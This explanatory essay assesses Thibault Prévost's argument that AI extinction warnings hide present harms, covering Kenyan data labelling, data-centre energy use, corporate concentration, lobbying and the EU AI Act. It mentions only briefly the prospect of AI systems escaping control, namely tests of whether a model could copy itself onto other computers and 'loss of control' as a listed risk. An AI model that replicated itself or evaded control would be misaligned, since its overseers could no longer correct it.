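# Thibault Prévost's argument that talk of AI apocalypse hides present harms

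## The book and the argument it makes

Thibault Prévost is a French freelance journalist who writes about new technologies. By 2024 he had worked for French media outlets for ten years, including Arrêt sur images, a subscriber-funded media criticism site where he writes a column. Lux Éditeur, a Montréal publisher, released his book *Les prophètes de l'IA: Pourquoi la Silicon Valley nous vend l'apocalypse* ("The Prophets of AI: Why Silicon Valley Is Selling Us the Apocalypse") on 3 October 2024. It is about the people who announce that artificial intelligence will save or destroy humanity. According to Lux, Prévost argues that these people want the public to believe they are all-powerful because that belief gives them power.

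### The warnings of 2023

Prévost wrote the book in response to the events of 2023. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within a few months people with no interest in computing were using it and arguing about it. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a Montréal professor who had helped to invent the methods behind such systems.

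On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of the leading companies signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, who had just left Google.

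Lux's English summary of the book presents these events as a single episode, in which the people who had developed the software, and grown richer by it, announced that it could wipe everyone out and called for a moratorium on research. This combines two separate documents. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the sentence on extinction, which did not call for a moratorium or any other measure. They did not sign the letter that asked for a pause, which would have covered only the training of the most powerful models. Musk best fits the publisher's description, since he had helped to found OpenAI, signed the March letter and started a rival company, xAI, in the same year. Many other signatories of both texts were academics with no AI company to promote.

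The May signatories feared an existential risk, meaning a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. People don't need a special moral theory to worry about that, especially if they expect the catastrophe within a few decades. But some of the philosophers and donors who put the subject on the agenda believe in longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral priorities today because future people could vastly outnumber those alive now. On this view, even a small reduction in the chance of extinction can outweigh large benefits to people alive today, so critics see it as a licence to neglect the living.

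### Whom Prévost calls prophets

According to the French jacket copy, some call these people "doomers" and others call them "techno-oligarchs". The book calls them "prophets". Lux describes them as engineers, researchers, philosophers, executives, investors and billionaires, mostly white men from the academic and business elites with backgrounds at Stanford, Oxford, Harvard and MIT. It says that one of them makes a prophecy in the press almost every week.

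Prévost's religious vocabulary lets him treat AI enthusiasts and alarmists as one group. On his reading, an AI that could save everyone and an AI that could annihilate everyone are the same godlike machine, and anyone who predicts either is vouching for its omnipotence. This grouping is a problem for the argument, because "doomers" and "techno-oligarchs" are not the same people. A philosopher who wants the laboratories closed and an investor who owns part of one may agree that the technology could be decisive, but they want opposite things done about it, and only the investor gains when the company's value rises. Some of the claims below fit the investor much better than the philosopher.

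### Five claims

The argument comes apart into five claims, which call for different kinds of evidence:

1. The people who warn of catastrophe also build the technology and profit from it.
2. Their warnings make the product look all-powerful to investors, the press and governments.
3. The warnings present the builders as the people fit to govern what they have built.
4. Attention moves from present harms to imagined ones.
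5. The technology cannot end the world, but it does threaten civil society and people's freedoms.

Most of this is in the English summary and jacket copy from the publisher, Lux. In the summary, Lux makes the point about profit and flatly asserts that the tool cannot bring about the end of time. In the jacket copy, it writes that AI start-ups now sell investors the imminence of the end times. In both, it says the prophets use their supposed omnipotence to gain or keep control, and in the summary it describes them as "playing messiah".

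The fourth claim, the distraction claim, is that talk of future AI catastrophe reduces the attention or action that present harms receive. Present harms are the damage that making and using AI already does to workers, the environment, rights and the distribution of power. Lux implies this claim without stating it outright in either text, since a public that fears a false danger while a real one grows is paying attention to the wrong danger. Lux does not mention badly paid data work, energy use or lobbying in either text. The harm Lux names is political, a threat to civil society and to freedoms.

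The distraction claim is also older than the book. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply to the March 2023 letter within days. The four had written a widely read paper on the dangers of large language models two years earlier. They objected that the letter's signatories focused on hypothetical risks and overlooked exploited workers, data taken without consent, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. Prévost's book belongs to this line of criticism, though his own emphasis seems to be on the salesmanship.

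The publisher's English text describes the tool as the threat to civil society, while its French text describes the prophets themselves as the threat, because they endanger freedoms by imposing their power. If the tool is the danger, a government could restrict its uses, in policing or hiring for instance. Those limits would not solve the problem if the danger lies in the people who own the tool, and the remedy would then have to address ownership and political influence.

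### How the claims depend on one another

Readers can easily check whether each person warning of an AI apocalypse profits from AI, and Altman and Amodei plainly do. But this alone does little to discredit their warnings. People are ordinarily more likely to believe a manufacturer that says its own product may be lethal, because the admission seems to go against the manufacturer's interests. Prévost therefore needs his second claim, that this particular admission benefits the people who make it.

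Warnings of AI apocalypse could benefit the people who make them. Someone who accepts that a technology may decide the fate of the species will also accept that it is worth a great deal of money, and a government that accepts this will not want a rival state to develop it first. But the warnings also frighten customers, invite regulation, and would be awkward if quoted in a lawsuit. Whether the benefits outweigh these harms is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between an investor and a parliament. Altman could be truly afraid and still gain from saying so. Lux goes further and asserts that the prophets want to be thought all-powerful so that they can better impose their power. That intention is much harder to show than a benefit.

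The claim about fitness to govern assumes both that the product is powerful and that those who know how to build a dangerous thing should control it. Many people who issue warnings reject the second premise. The signatories of the March letter wrote that such decisions must not be left to unelected technology leaders, and they asked for public regulators with real powers and for liability when AI causes harm. Warnings about AI can therefore also support taking control away from the companies. Whether firms have used these warnings to their own advantage depends on what they ask of legislators, as in OpenAI's lobbying over the European Union's AI Act.

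The claim that talk of AI apocalypse distracts from present harms requires that attention be scarce, so that a headline about extinction replaces one about wages or electricity instead of adding to the total coverage of AI. It does not depend on the speaker's financial interests, since a professor who owns no shares could draw reporters away from a data-labelling office as well as a chief executive could.

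All four of these claims could be true even if AI could end the world. A company can profit and gain influence from a true warning, and a true warning can still draw attention away from other subjects. Nor would proof that the apocalypse is impossible show that anybody gains by predicting it. The fifth claim affects how bad the distraction would be, because any attention given to an imaginary danger is wasted. If the danger is real, the public has to divide its effort between two real problems, and "hiding" is too strong a word for what the warnings do.

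The word "cannot" in Lux's English summary is a weak point in Prévost's argument because it is a prediction about technology that does not yet exist. Hinton and Bengio, who know the technology as well as anyone, disagree with it. Prévost hardly needs the prediction. A system far short of godlike can be used for surveillance or to concentrate wealth, and his criticism of how the industry sells AI would stand if he said only that the danger is uncertain.

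### The columns of 2026

Two years after the book, Prévost was still making the argument in "Clic gauche" ("left click"), a series for Arrêt sur images. His September column, *L'IA va tous nous tuer* (2026) ("AI is going to kill us all"), criticises journalists and is subtitled as the anatomy of a journalistic failure. In the summary above the article, he lists what made up one week's "media panic": a computer hack by a "civilisation" of machines, the apocalyptic prophecy of a "whistleblower" from OpenAI and Anthropic, and estimates of the probability of extinction. He adds that all of this greatly pleases the industry.

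He does not name the whistleblower there. It may be Jacob Coxon, a British researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, according to *Intelligence Artificielle* (2026), an article on the reader-written site AgoraVox. Someone who leaves a company and then denounces it does not fit well with the claim that those who warn also profit. The complaint in the standfirst is that the industry enjoys the effect of the warning, whatever the speaker's motive.

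Others in the French press made a similar case that autumn. In the standfirst to *Pourquoi l'IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026), the labour magazine NVO described the extinction theory as a belief that lets the technology giants steer democratic debate and influence regulation of their sector. NVO also said that research tirelessly refutes the theory, which is an overstatement, because researchers disagree about the risk and their findings have not settled the question.

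Lux's English summary of the book ends with an unanswered question about what can be done about this "amalgam of authoritarianism and capitalism". Prévost comes closest to answering it in his August column, *Tout le monde déteste l'algorithme* (2026) ("Everybody hates the algorithm"). He writes that opposition to AI, to data centres and to what he calls Silicon Valley's deadly project is at last becoming mainstream, in the West as well as in the global South, and that the French left should take up the cause before the presidential election. Data centres are part of the physical side of the industry, which is missing from the publisher's account of the book.

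The August column is a little hard to reconcile with the distraction claim. If resistance to data centres went mainstream in a year when extinction was also in the headlines, the warnings cannot have hidden the data centres very well. Prévost could answer that the movement would have grown sooner without the warnings, and his "at last" suggests some impatience with its pace. But the movement's growth cannot by itself confirm that.

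## The harms said to be hidden: data work, energy and materials, corporate power

Critics of the AI industry usually say that talk of extinction hides three harms: the treatment of the people who prepare the industry's data, the electricity and raw materials its computers consume, and the power of the few companies that own the results. Lux's texts about the book discuss only corporate power. Prévost's August column also discusses data centres. The argument about data work comes mostly from others, including workers in Nairobi who have done it.

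### Data work

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. It picks up grammar and facts, but also the ability to produce threats and descriptions of child abuse. Developers use human judgements to correct this. To build a filter, they have workers read thousands of passages and mark the ones that describe, say, sexual violence. A smaller program learns from those labels to recognise such text, and developers use it to clean training data or block answers. Other workers compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and developers train the model towards the preferred kind of answer.

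Training AI for a specialised task requires people to label data specific to that task. *New Report by AFP* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces an investigation by the news agency AFP that gives a grim example. People have to sort and annotate thousands of crime scene photographs before a system can learn to write an autopsy report.

Antonio Casilli, a sociologist at the engineering school Télécom Paris who has studied this labour for years, helped AFP's reporter find sources. *The Trainer, the Verifier, the Imitator* (2020), which he wrote with Paola Tubaro and Marion Coville, describes three jobs that people do for AI: they prepare the data, check what the system produces, and sometimes do by hand what the customer believes a machine is doing. Checking continues as long as the product is in use, so Casilli rejects the idea that data work is a temporary stage on the way to full automation. A text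 of his in *Sujet de colle*, a French class handout, follows Simon, an intern at a company with a recommendation app, who learns that people in Mozambique and Uganda click on images to train such software. The training never finishes because the app's users keep changing and wanting new offers.

Casilli says there are millions of these workers, paid a few cents a click, but that nobody knows the exact number. His definition of digital labour is broad and includes delivery riders and drivers, who generate data through an app while they work, so any total depends heavily on which workers the researcher counts.

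AI developers employ few of these people directly. Some hire a contractor with its own office staff, and others use an online platform that pays freelancers by the task. The best-known example of the first arrangement is OpenAI's contract with Sama, a San Francisco company whose staff work in East Africa. TIME magazine published the terms in January 2023. OpenAI needed labelled examples of violent and sexual text to build a safety filter for what became ChatGPT. According to Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think*, which summarises TIME's investigation, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the Kenyan workers took home about $1.32 to $2.

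The workers therefore received between 11% and 16% of the fee. Sama kept the rest, part of which paid for offices, benefits and supervisors. The contract was worth $200,000, which at that fee buys 16,000 hours, or about eight people's work for a year. The case became famous because of what the workers had to read and who the client was, and it is a poor guide to how much the industry spends on labelling.

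One of the workers told TIME about having recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse. Sama said it offered counselling, but BigDATAwire reports that workers found the service hard to use because of their productivity targets, and two said managers had refused them individual sessions.

Sama defended the pay as good by local standards. It told Quartz that it paid between 26,600 and 40,000 Kenyan shillings a month ($210 to $323), more than double the minimum wage and well above a living wage. Windows Central made a similar point, comparing the hourly rate to what a Kenyan secretary or schoolteacher earns. When Sama ended the contract eight months early, in February 2022, most of the roughly three dozen workers moved to lower-paid projects and lost a $70 monthly bonus for explicit material. Others lost their jobs. One said the work had been a way to provide for their families.

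This is a serious reply because it explains why people take the jobs and why a boycott could leave them worse off. Sama's managers told staff that the company had dropped OpenAI partly because of bad publicity from an earlier TIME investigation, so press attention may have reduced the workers' income. But workers who earn more than they would elsewhere can still suffer psychological injuries and go without treatment. Comparing their pay with that of other Kenyan jobs also doesn't show whether the client could afford to pay more.

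Later evidence also counts against the claim about a living wage. Fairwork (2025), a research project at the University of Oxford that scores employers out of ten, gave Sama five points in 2023 and three in 2025. It confirmed that Sama paid more than the legal minimum, and on time. But even after a rise in August 2025, Sama's lowest salary in Kenya was 30,805 shillings a month (about $238), which was below independent estimates of a living wage. Sama had left dependants out of its calculation of food costs, and food is usually the largest expense in a poor household.

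The fall in the score overstates the decline. In 2023 Fairwork gave points for promises, but in 2025 it gave them only for changes it could confirm. It could not confirm seven of Sama's 24 earlier commitments, though it did find improvements, including contracts that now last as long as the project. Jobs remained insecure because Sama had no permanent contracts, even for people with several years' service, and "benched" workers between projects, leaving them to wait without pay to learn whether the company wanted them back. Fairwork's evidence on daily life came from interviews with 32 people, out of a workforce of more than 3,000 in Kenya alone.

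Freelancers can be worse off. Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association* describes graduates who buy their own computers and fast internet connections and earn a few cents per task. Columbia Journalism Review recounts that the Washington Post interviewed 36 current and former freelancers for Scale AI and found that the American labelling company routinely delayed or cancelled payments.

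Kenyan data workers have organised in response. Ephantus Kanyugi and nine others formed a collective at the end of 2023. They wanted a trade union, but forming one proved difficult under Kenyan conditions, so in early 2025 they founded the Data Labelers Association, according to WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*. Joan Kinyua, a former labeller, is its president. By June 2026 it had 1,100 members. That month it joined other Kenyan groups in pressing the International Labour Conference in Geneva for a convention on platform work, The Standard (2026) reported.

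The most recent pay figures come from the association's own survey, which collected 57 responses around the time Meta ended its contract with Sama and more than 1,000 people lost their jobs. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports that men had earned an average of about 26,100 shillings (roughly $200) in the previous month from their main platform or employer, and women about 21,800 (roughly $170). Most earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, but only two in ten men and none of the women earned enough to cover living costs plus the equipment, power and insurance that a self-employed worker has to buy. Women also worked an average of 20 unpaid hours a month.

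The 57 workers volunteered during mass redundancies, so they are not a fair sample of Kenya's data workers. Nine in ten said they feared for their future, as anyone might at such a time. But the results match Fairwork's finding that pay is above the legal minimum and below what a household needs. Sama's 2023 reply was accurate about the legal minimum but doubtful about household needs.

### Energy and materials

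AI models are trained and answer users' questions in data centres, buildings full of computers that run day and night and need constant cooling. In December, *« Data center bombs »* (Kloetzli, 2026) set out the usual criticisms of data centres, which are that they consume electricity, minerals and water and emit greenhouse gases and fine particles.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, has the best global figures for electricity use. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025, the trade publication Enlit World reported in April 2026. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, as summarised by Asianet Newsable, projects that they will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the rise.

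The rise is 515 terawatt-hours, of which AI accounts for about 386. The world uses around 28,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, so AI's additional demand by 2030 would equal about 1.4% of today's world consumption, on top of what AI already uses. Because other uses will also grow, the share used by all data centres would rise from about 1.7% to about 3%. The projection implies fast growth in data centres' consumption, at almost 16% a year for five years.

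Data centres' share of global electricity use does not show their local effect, because companies cluster them near fast network connections and cheap land. A single large campus can draw as much power as a city. In Ireland, data centres used 21% of metered electricity in 2023, according to the Central Statistics Office. The IEA found that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and it does not expect all of them to go ahead.

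Households can pay for data centres' electricity demand even if they never use a chatbot. When demand rises faster than supply, a grid operator has to pay power stations more to be available at peak times, and it passes the cost on to every customer. PJM runs the grid for some 67 million people in the eastern United States. Its independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres had added $9.3 billion to these payments for the year from June 2025. That is about $140 per person, though businesses pay part of it.

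Many data centres cool their machines by evaporating water, and power stations use more to generate the electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that American data centres of all kinds consumed 66 billion litres directly in 2023 and about 800 billion through their power supply. American farms draw as much for irrigation in about four hours as the data centres consumed directly that year. This direct use matters mainly in dry counties where a data centre and a town share a supply.

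Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, says that new technology has largely solved the cooling problem. Atlantico's *Nvidia affirme que le problème de la consommation d’eau de l’IA* (2026) asks whether operators can deploy the technology on a large scale. Even if they can, most of the water is used at power stations, and better cooling reduces that use only to the extent that it saves electricity.

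The harms of mining are harder to attribute to AI. Servers contain copper, silicon, rare earths and small amounts of other metals such as gallium and tantalum. In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the IEA estimated that data centres would need about 2% of the world's current copper supply in 2030 and over a tenth of its current supply of gallium, which comes almost entirely from China. Some tantalum comes from eastern Congo, where the M23 rebel group was raising at least $800,000 a month by taxing the trade from one mining area, according to a 2024 report by United Nations experts. But phones and cars also use tantalum, and an AI company buying servers is one of many customers at the end of a long supply chain, so its share of the blame is hard to work out.

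The industry responds to concerns about energy by pointing to efficiency gains. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text question to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as nine seconds of television, and that the figure had fallen 33-fold in a year. The figure leaves out training, but it does show that a single question has little environmental effect. Greater efficiency has not reduced total consumption, however. Cheaper answers encourage companies to put AI into more products and to run it for longer on each task, and the IEA's projection of doubled consumption comes after those gains. A Northern Virginia resident's electricity bill depends on that total and on who pays for the new power lines.

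### Corporate power

Whatever the prophets' motives, the concentration of power in their industry is easy to document.

At the first stage of the AI supply chain, Nvidia designs most of the processors used to train large models. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, with machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. All three companies are hard to compete with, because a new factory costs tens of billions of dollars and programmers have spent years writing software for Nvidia's products. Google and Amazon design their own chips, but they are also two of the three companies that dominate the next stage, cloud computing.

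That stage is the cloud, the renting out of computing power. In *Data centers en France*, Kloetzli (2026) cites a European Commission forecast that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will operate 65% of Europe's data centres by 2028. In her headline, she calls the French promise of "digital sovereignty" a smokescreen. If the forecast is right, a country could host many data centres and still depend on three American companies to run them.

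Few firms can afford to compete in AI. World spending on data centres may double in two years and pass $2 trillion in 2028, according to a forecast Rahmoune (2026) reported in *Data centers* for the French technology site Clubic in October. The companies that can spend on this scale have also bought stakes in the AI laboratories. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and Amazon and Google have each invested billions in Anthropic while selling it computing power. A start-up competing with these laboratories will probably have to rent computing power from one of their shareholders.

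Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public separates ownership from voting control. According to Fortune's description of the October 2026 listing documents, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost every other question, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote. The seven co-founders hold that share through their own company, so they could still outvote an investor who bought every share on the market. Their control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended.

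Anthropic's founders include Dario Amodei, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so the company is a good test of Prévost's argument. The obvious defence of its structure is that these rules let the founders and the trust refuse to sell a dangerous model when ordinary shareholders might insist on selling it. But the same rules protect them if they are wrong or change their minds about safety. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens the suggestion that they are simply after money. The complaint about power still stands, because the seven of them can give away that equity and keep the decisive vote over a very influential company.

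The best evidence against a lasting monopoly comes from China. Several Chinese companies publish the weights of their models, the learned numbers that make a model work, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify them. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and writer, calculated in December 2026 that the best of these, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. A hospital or ministry that distrusts OpenAI therefore has a real alternative, and American laboratories cannot charge whatever they like for abilities that will be free to download within months.

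However, the competition is mostly between models, and it depends on Chinese companies continuing to release theirs for free. Running a large model still takes racks of expensive chips, which many customers will rent from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Open weights make it much less likely that one laboratory will control AI, but they do little to reduce the concentration of hardware ownership.

### How hidden the harms are

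Corporate power is the least hidden of the three. Anthropic had to disclose its voting rules to sell shares, and the business press explained them within days. The public may not read such documents, but that was already true of company prospectuses long before anyone worried that AI could cause extinction.

Data centres have become an ordinary political issue. In another article with a headline beginning *Data centers* (2026), Rahmoune asked the day after the American midterm elections whether the Democrats' victory would slow construction, and pointed to Texas, Ohio and Georgia. In France, Regards' *GAFAM ou pas, l’IA ne pousse pas dans les nuages* set the AI policies of two leading figures of the left, Jean-Luc Mélenchon and Raphaël Glucksmann, against the American revolts over AI's burdens. The IEA publishes global totals, but there are gaps in the data on what a particular site consumes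 and how much of that is for AI. For those figures, a resident may have to rely on the operator's word.

Data work is the hardest of the three to see, even though journalists have covered it. AFP's investigation ran in more than 30 national outlets, in four languages. Koebler's *'A.I. Is African Intelligence'* (2026) describes Michael Geoffrey Asia, who spent eight hours a day in Kenya labelling pornography. Olage's *Gig Workers in Kenya Struggle With Unsafe Conditions and Falling Earnings* (2026) summarises a report on platform work that Human Rights Watch published in May 2026. But readers cannot find out how many of these workers there are, or what the typical one earns, because no official count exists and the available studies rest on a few dozen people each.

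Subcontracting explains much of that ignorance. A laboratory can say the workers work for another company, and the contractor can keep researchers out. Sama took part in Fairwork's 2025 assessment but did not give the team access to its offices or approve a survey of all its staff, so Fairwork had to find interviewees through unions, academics and social media.

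## Lobbying, industry calls for regulation and the EU AI Act

Legislators could end some of this ignorance by making AI companies report what their contractors pay and what each data centre consumes. Critics of the industry say that companies head off such laws by publicly calling for rules on dangers that are years away while privately opposing rules on what they do now. A company that succeeds looks responsible while giving up almost nothing, because a law about machines nobody has built doesn't change how it treats people today.

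O'Keeffe (2026), a free-market critic, argues in *IA : les géants veulent des règles qui les protègent* that the safeguards AI bosses propose could protect them from what they fear most, new competitors. This would be regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry shapes the rules to suit itself. It usually works through fixed costs. A safety programme that cost $10 million a year would take 0.02% of revenue at a company with annual sales of $50 billion, but a tenth of the money at a start-up that had raised $100 million from investors.

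If the first accusation is right, companies only want to look responsible, so they want rules that cost them nothing. If O'Keeffe is right, they want expensive rules, provided that their rivals suffer more. An expensive law about catastrophe is therefore a good test, because companies should resist it if the first accusation is right and welcome it if O'Keeffe is.

Prévost comes close to the first accusation in the standfirst to his September column, where he complains that the panic pleases the industry. But he doesn't name a law there that the industry hopes to gain from the panic, and the summary of his book on Lux éditeur's *Foreign Rights* page does not mention the AI Act. Other French journalists connect the warnings to legislation. In *IA : à qui profite la peur de la fin du monde ?*, Benoit (2026) writes that a deliberately vague "existential risk" brings in investors' money, lets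 the AI giants write the rules and makes people forget energy use and threatened jobs.

### OpenAI in May and June 2023

The usual evidence is what OpenAI did over five weeks in 2023. On 16 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee for regulation. He proposed a federal agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of ability and could revoke those licences. Developers would have to test, for instance, whether a model could copy itself onto other computers, and would be audited by outside experts. He added that the rules should not burden small companies.

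On 24 May Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act, which the European Parliament was then amending, and would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. On 30 May he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction.

On 20 June 2023, TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had repeatedly argued in 2022 that EU officials should not class its general-purpose systems as "high risk" (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*). These systems included GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and the image generator Dall-E 2. The classification would have imposed strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. The text that the Parliament had approved on 14 June did not treat such systems as high-risk in themselves.

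The case is weaker than it first looks. OpenAI wrote to the officials before it released ChatGPT and months before Altman testified to the Senate, so it was not undermining a position it had taken in public. It told TIME that policymakers had asked for its views. Its argument was also reasonable, since the same text model can help a pupil with an essay or help an employer reject job applicants, and only the second use obviously calls for strict rules. Altman also made his threat to leave openly, in front of journalists.

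Still, OpenAI asked one government to license future systems while it resisted duties that another wanted to impose on systems the company already sold. Altman later turned against licensing too. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before the release of a powerful model would be "disastrous", the Washington Post reported.

OpenAI was one of many companies lobbying in Brussels. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, draws on the EU's public registers of meetings. It found that senior European Commission officials had held 97 meetings on AI that year, 84 of them with companies and trade associations. About two thirds of the meetings that members of the Parliament held on the subject were with business. The registers leave out phone calls and meetings with junior staff, and they don't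 show what lobbyists asked for or whether officials agreed.

### What the Act requires

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted uses of AI by risk, banning a few and placing heavy duties on those classed as high-risk. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the Parliament and the member states later added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. The final law, published in July 2024, contains both sets of rules.

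The high-risk route depends on what a system is for, and covers products such as medical devices and eight sensitive areas, among them hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. The other route applies to general-purpose models according to what they can do, whatever people use them for. All developers of these models have some duties, and developers of the most capable have more because the Act presumes that those models pose systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society. The presumption applies once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about a month's work for ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed. The developer must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

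The AI Act addresses discrimination more fully than any other present harm. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for bias and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Public bodies must assess the effect on people's rights before using such a system, and anyone seriously affected by a decision can demand an explanation. The Act also bans some practices, including the use of software meant to read employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

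The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for obeying EU copyright law, which lets authors and publishers refuse to have their work mined for data. Developers must also publish a summary of what they trained the model on, but the Act does not require them to pay for the copyrighted work they use.

The AI Act requires little disclosure of energy use. Developers must record a model's known or estimated energy consumption and give the figure to regulators on request, but they need not publish it. Most open models are exempt. The figure also covers a model rather than a data centre, so it is little help to someone who lives beside one. A separate EU directive on energy efficiency requires operators of larger data centres to report their electricity and water use, but the Commission publishes only aggregate figures.

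Data workers are almost absent from the AI Act. It mentions labelling as a factor in data quality, and developers of high-risk systems must document how they did it, but not what they paid workers, how long those people worked or whether anyone offered them counselling after a day of reading about abuse. Employers must warn their staff before using a high-risk system on them, which protects workers managed by AI but not those who train it. The EU's directive on platform work applies only to work done inside the Union, so it doesn't cover a freelancer in Nairobi either.

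The AI Act does not address market power either. Having many business users can help put a model in the systemic-risk tier, but this leads to more testing and does not limit what the model's owner may buy or control. Europe deals with dominance through competition law and, since June 2026, through a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act meant to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers. ICWA's *Who serves whom?* (2026) reviews a book by the Canadian writer Cory Doctorow, who calls hype and doom two sides of one sales pitch. His remedies are antitrust enforcement and labour organising, which would need laws other than the AI Act.

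Talk of extinction doesn't explain these gaps, because the dates don't fit. The Commission left out data workers' pay and market power in 2021, two years before the warnings, because it was writing a product-safety law. The duties on energy and copyright came in with the chapter on general-purpose models. The Parliament worked on that chapter in the spring of 2023, when the warnings were most prominent, so legislators were able to consider extinction and present harms at the same time.

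### The code of practice and the delay

The Act sets out the duties on general-purpose models in broad terms. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and finished in July 2025, explains how a company can meet them. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

The critics have better evidence from the Act's code of practice. Its first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that signatories would have to assess. The final version lists four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies still have to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further dangers, but they have more freedom to decide that there are none. The drafters had a legal reason to remove discrimination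 from the list, because the Act defines systemic risks as specific to the most capable models, and even a simple hiring program can discriminate.

Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl investigated the drafting in *Coded for privileged access* (2025), using interviews with participants and companies' lobbying papers. They found that the developers of large models had their own workshops with the people leading the work, while other groups had fewer chances to speak. These findings show unequal access but do not establish that the companies got discrimination moved down the list.

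The conduct of Musk's company xAI fits the first accusation, since it signed the chapter on safety and security but rejected the ones on transparency and copyright. But Meta refused the whole code, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed all of it.

The drafters' reason is less reassuring because the high-risk route, which does cover hiring, is not yet in force. It was due to apply to the eight sensitive areas from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 as part of a package of amendments, the "digital omnibus", and the member states approved the changes in June 2026, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Some other high-risk duties are delayed until 2028, according to El Español's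 *El AI Act entra en una nueva fase* (2026).

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as planned. It can demand documents, test models and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Europe has therefore delayed protections for job applicants and borrowers while keeping to its timetable for the most capable models, as one would expect if distant dangers had drawn attention away from present ones.

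The arguments for the delay, however, were mostly about late technical standards and politicians' worries about competitiveness, and had little to do with distant dangers. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act asks too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only bought time. The package also strengthened the law against one present harm by extending the restrictions on non-consensual sexual deepfakes and AI-generated images of child abuse, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*.

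### Mistral and the French government

Some of the hardest lobbying against the Act came from people who dismiss the idea of an AI apocalypse. Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind engineer, co-founded the Paris company Mistral in 2023 to compete with OpenAI. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was one of its advisers and shareholders. In November 2023, with negotiations on the Act almost over, France, Germany and Italy proposed that makers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties, instead of binding duties. In December they failed to keep binding duties out of the Act. But the models Mistral had at the time fell below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations and so avoided the duties that applied above it, and open models were given exemptions.

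Mensch talks about AI doom much as Prévost does. In an interview for *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI* (Hogg, 2024), he called the fascination with superhuman machines "very religious" and said the rhetoric was "about creating God". He also asked for light regulation in Europe, which Hogg notes may help explain why he plays down the danger. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he called the warnings a diversion from AI's influence on how people think and vote. In June he said that OpenAI and Anthropic want regulation simply to stop competitors from catching up (franceinfo, *Solidifier des monopoles*, 2026).

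Mensch could be right about his rivals, but if a financial interest is a reason to doubt Altman's warnings, it is also a reason to doubt Mensch's dismissals. In July 2025 Mistral joined Airbus, ASML and dozens of other European companies in asking for a two-year pause in the Act, covering both the high-risk duties and those on general-purpose models. Legislators are also influenced by stories that have nothing to do with extinction. The French think tank Ifri (2024) includes the race for power and the fear of decline among the narratives that steer AI's early regulation. In Europe the fear of decline has probably done more to weaken the rules than stories about extinction have.

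### American laws on catastrophe

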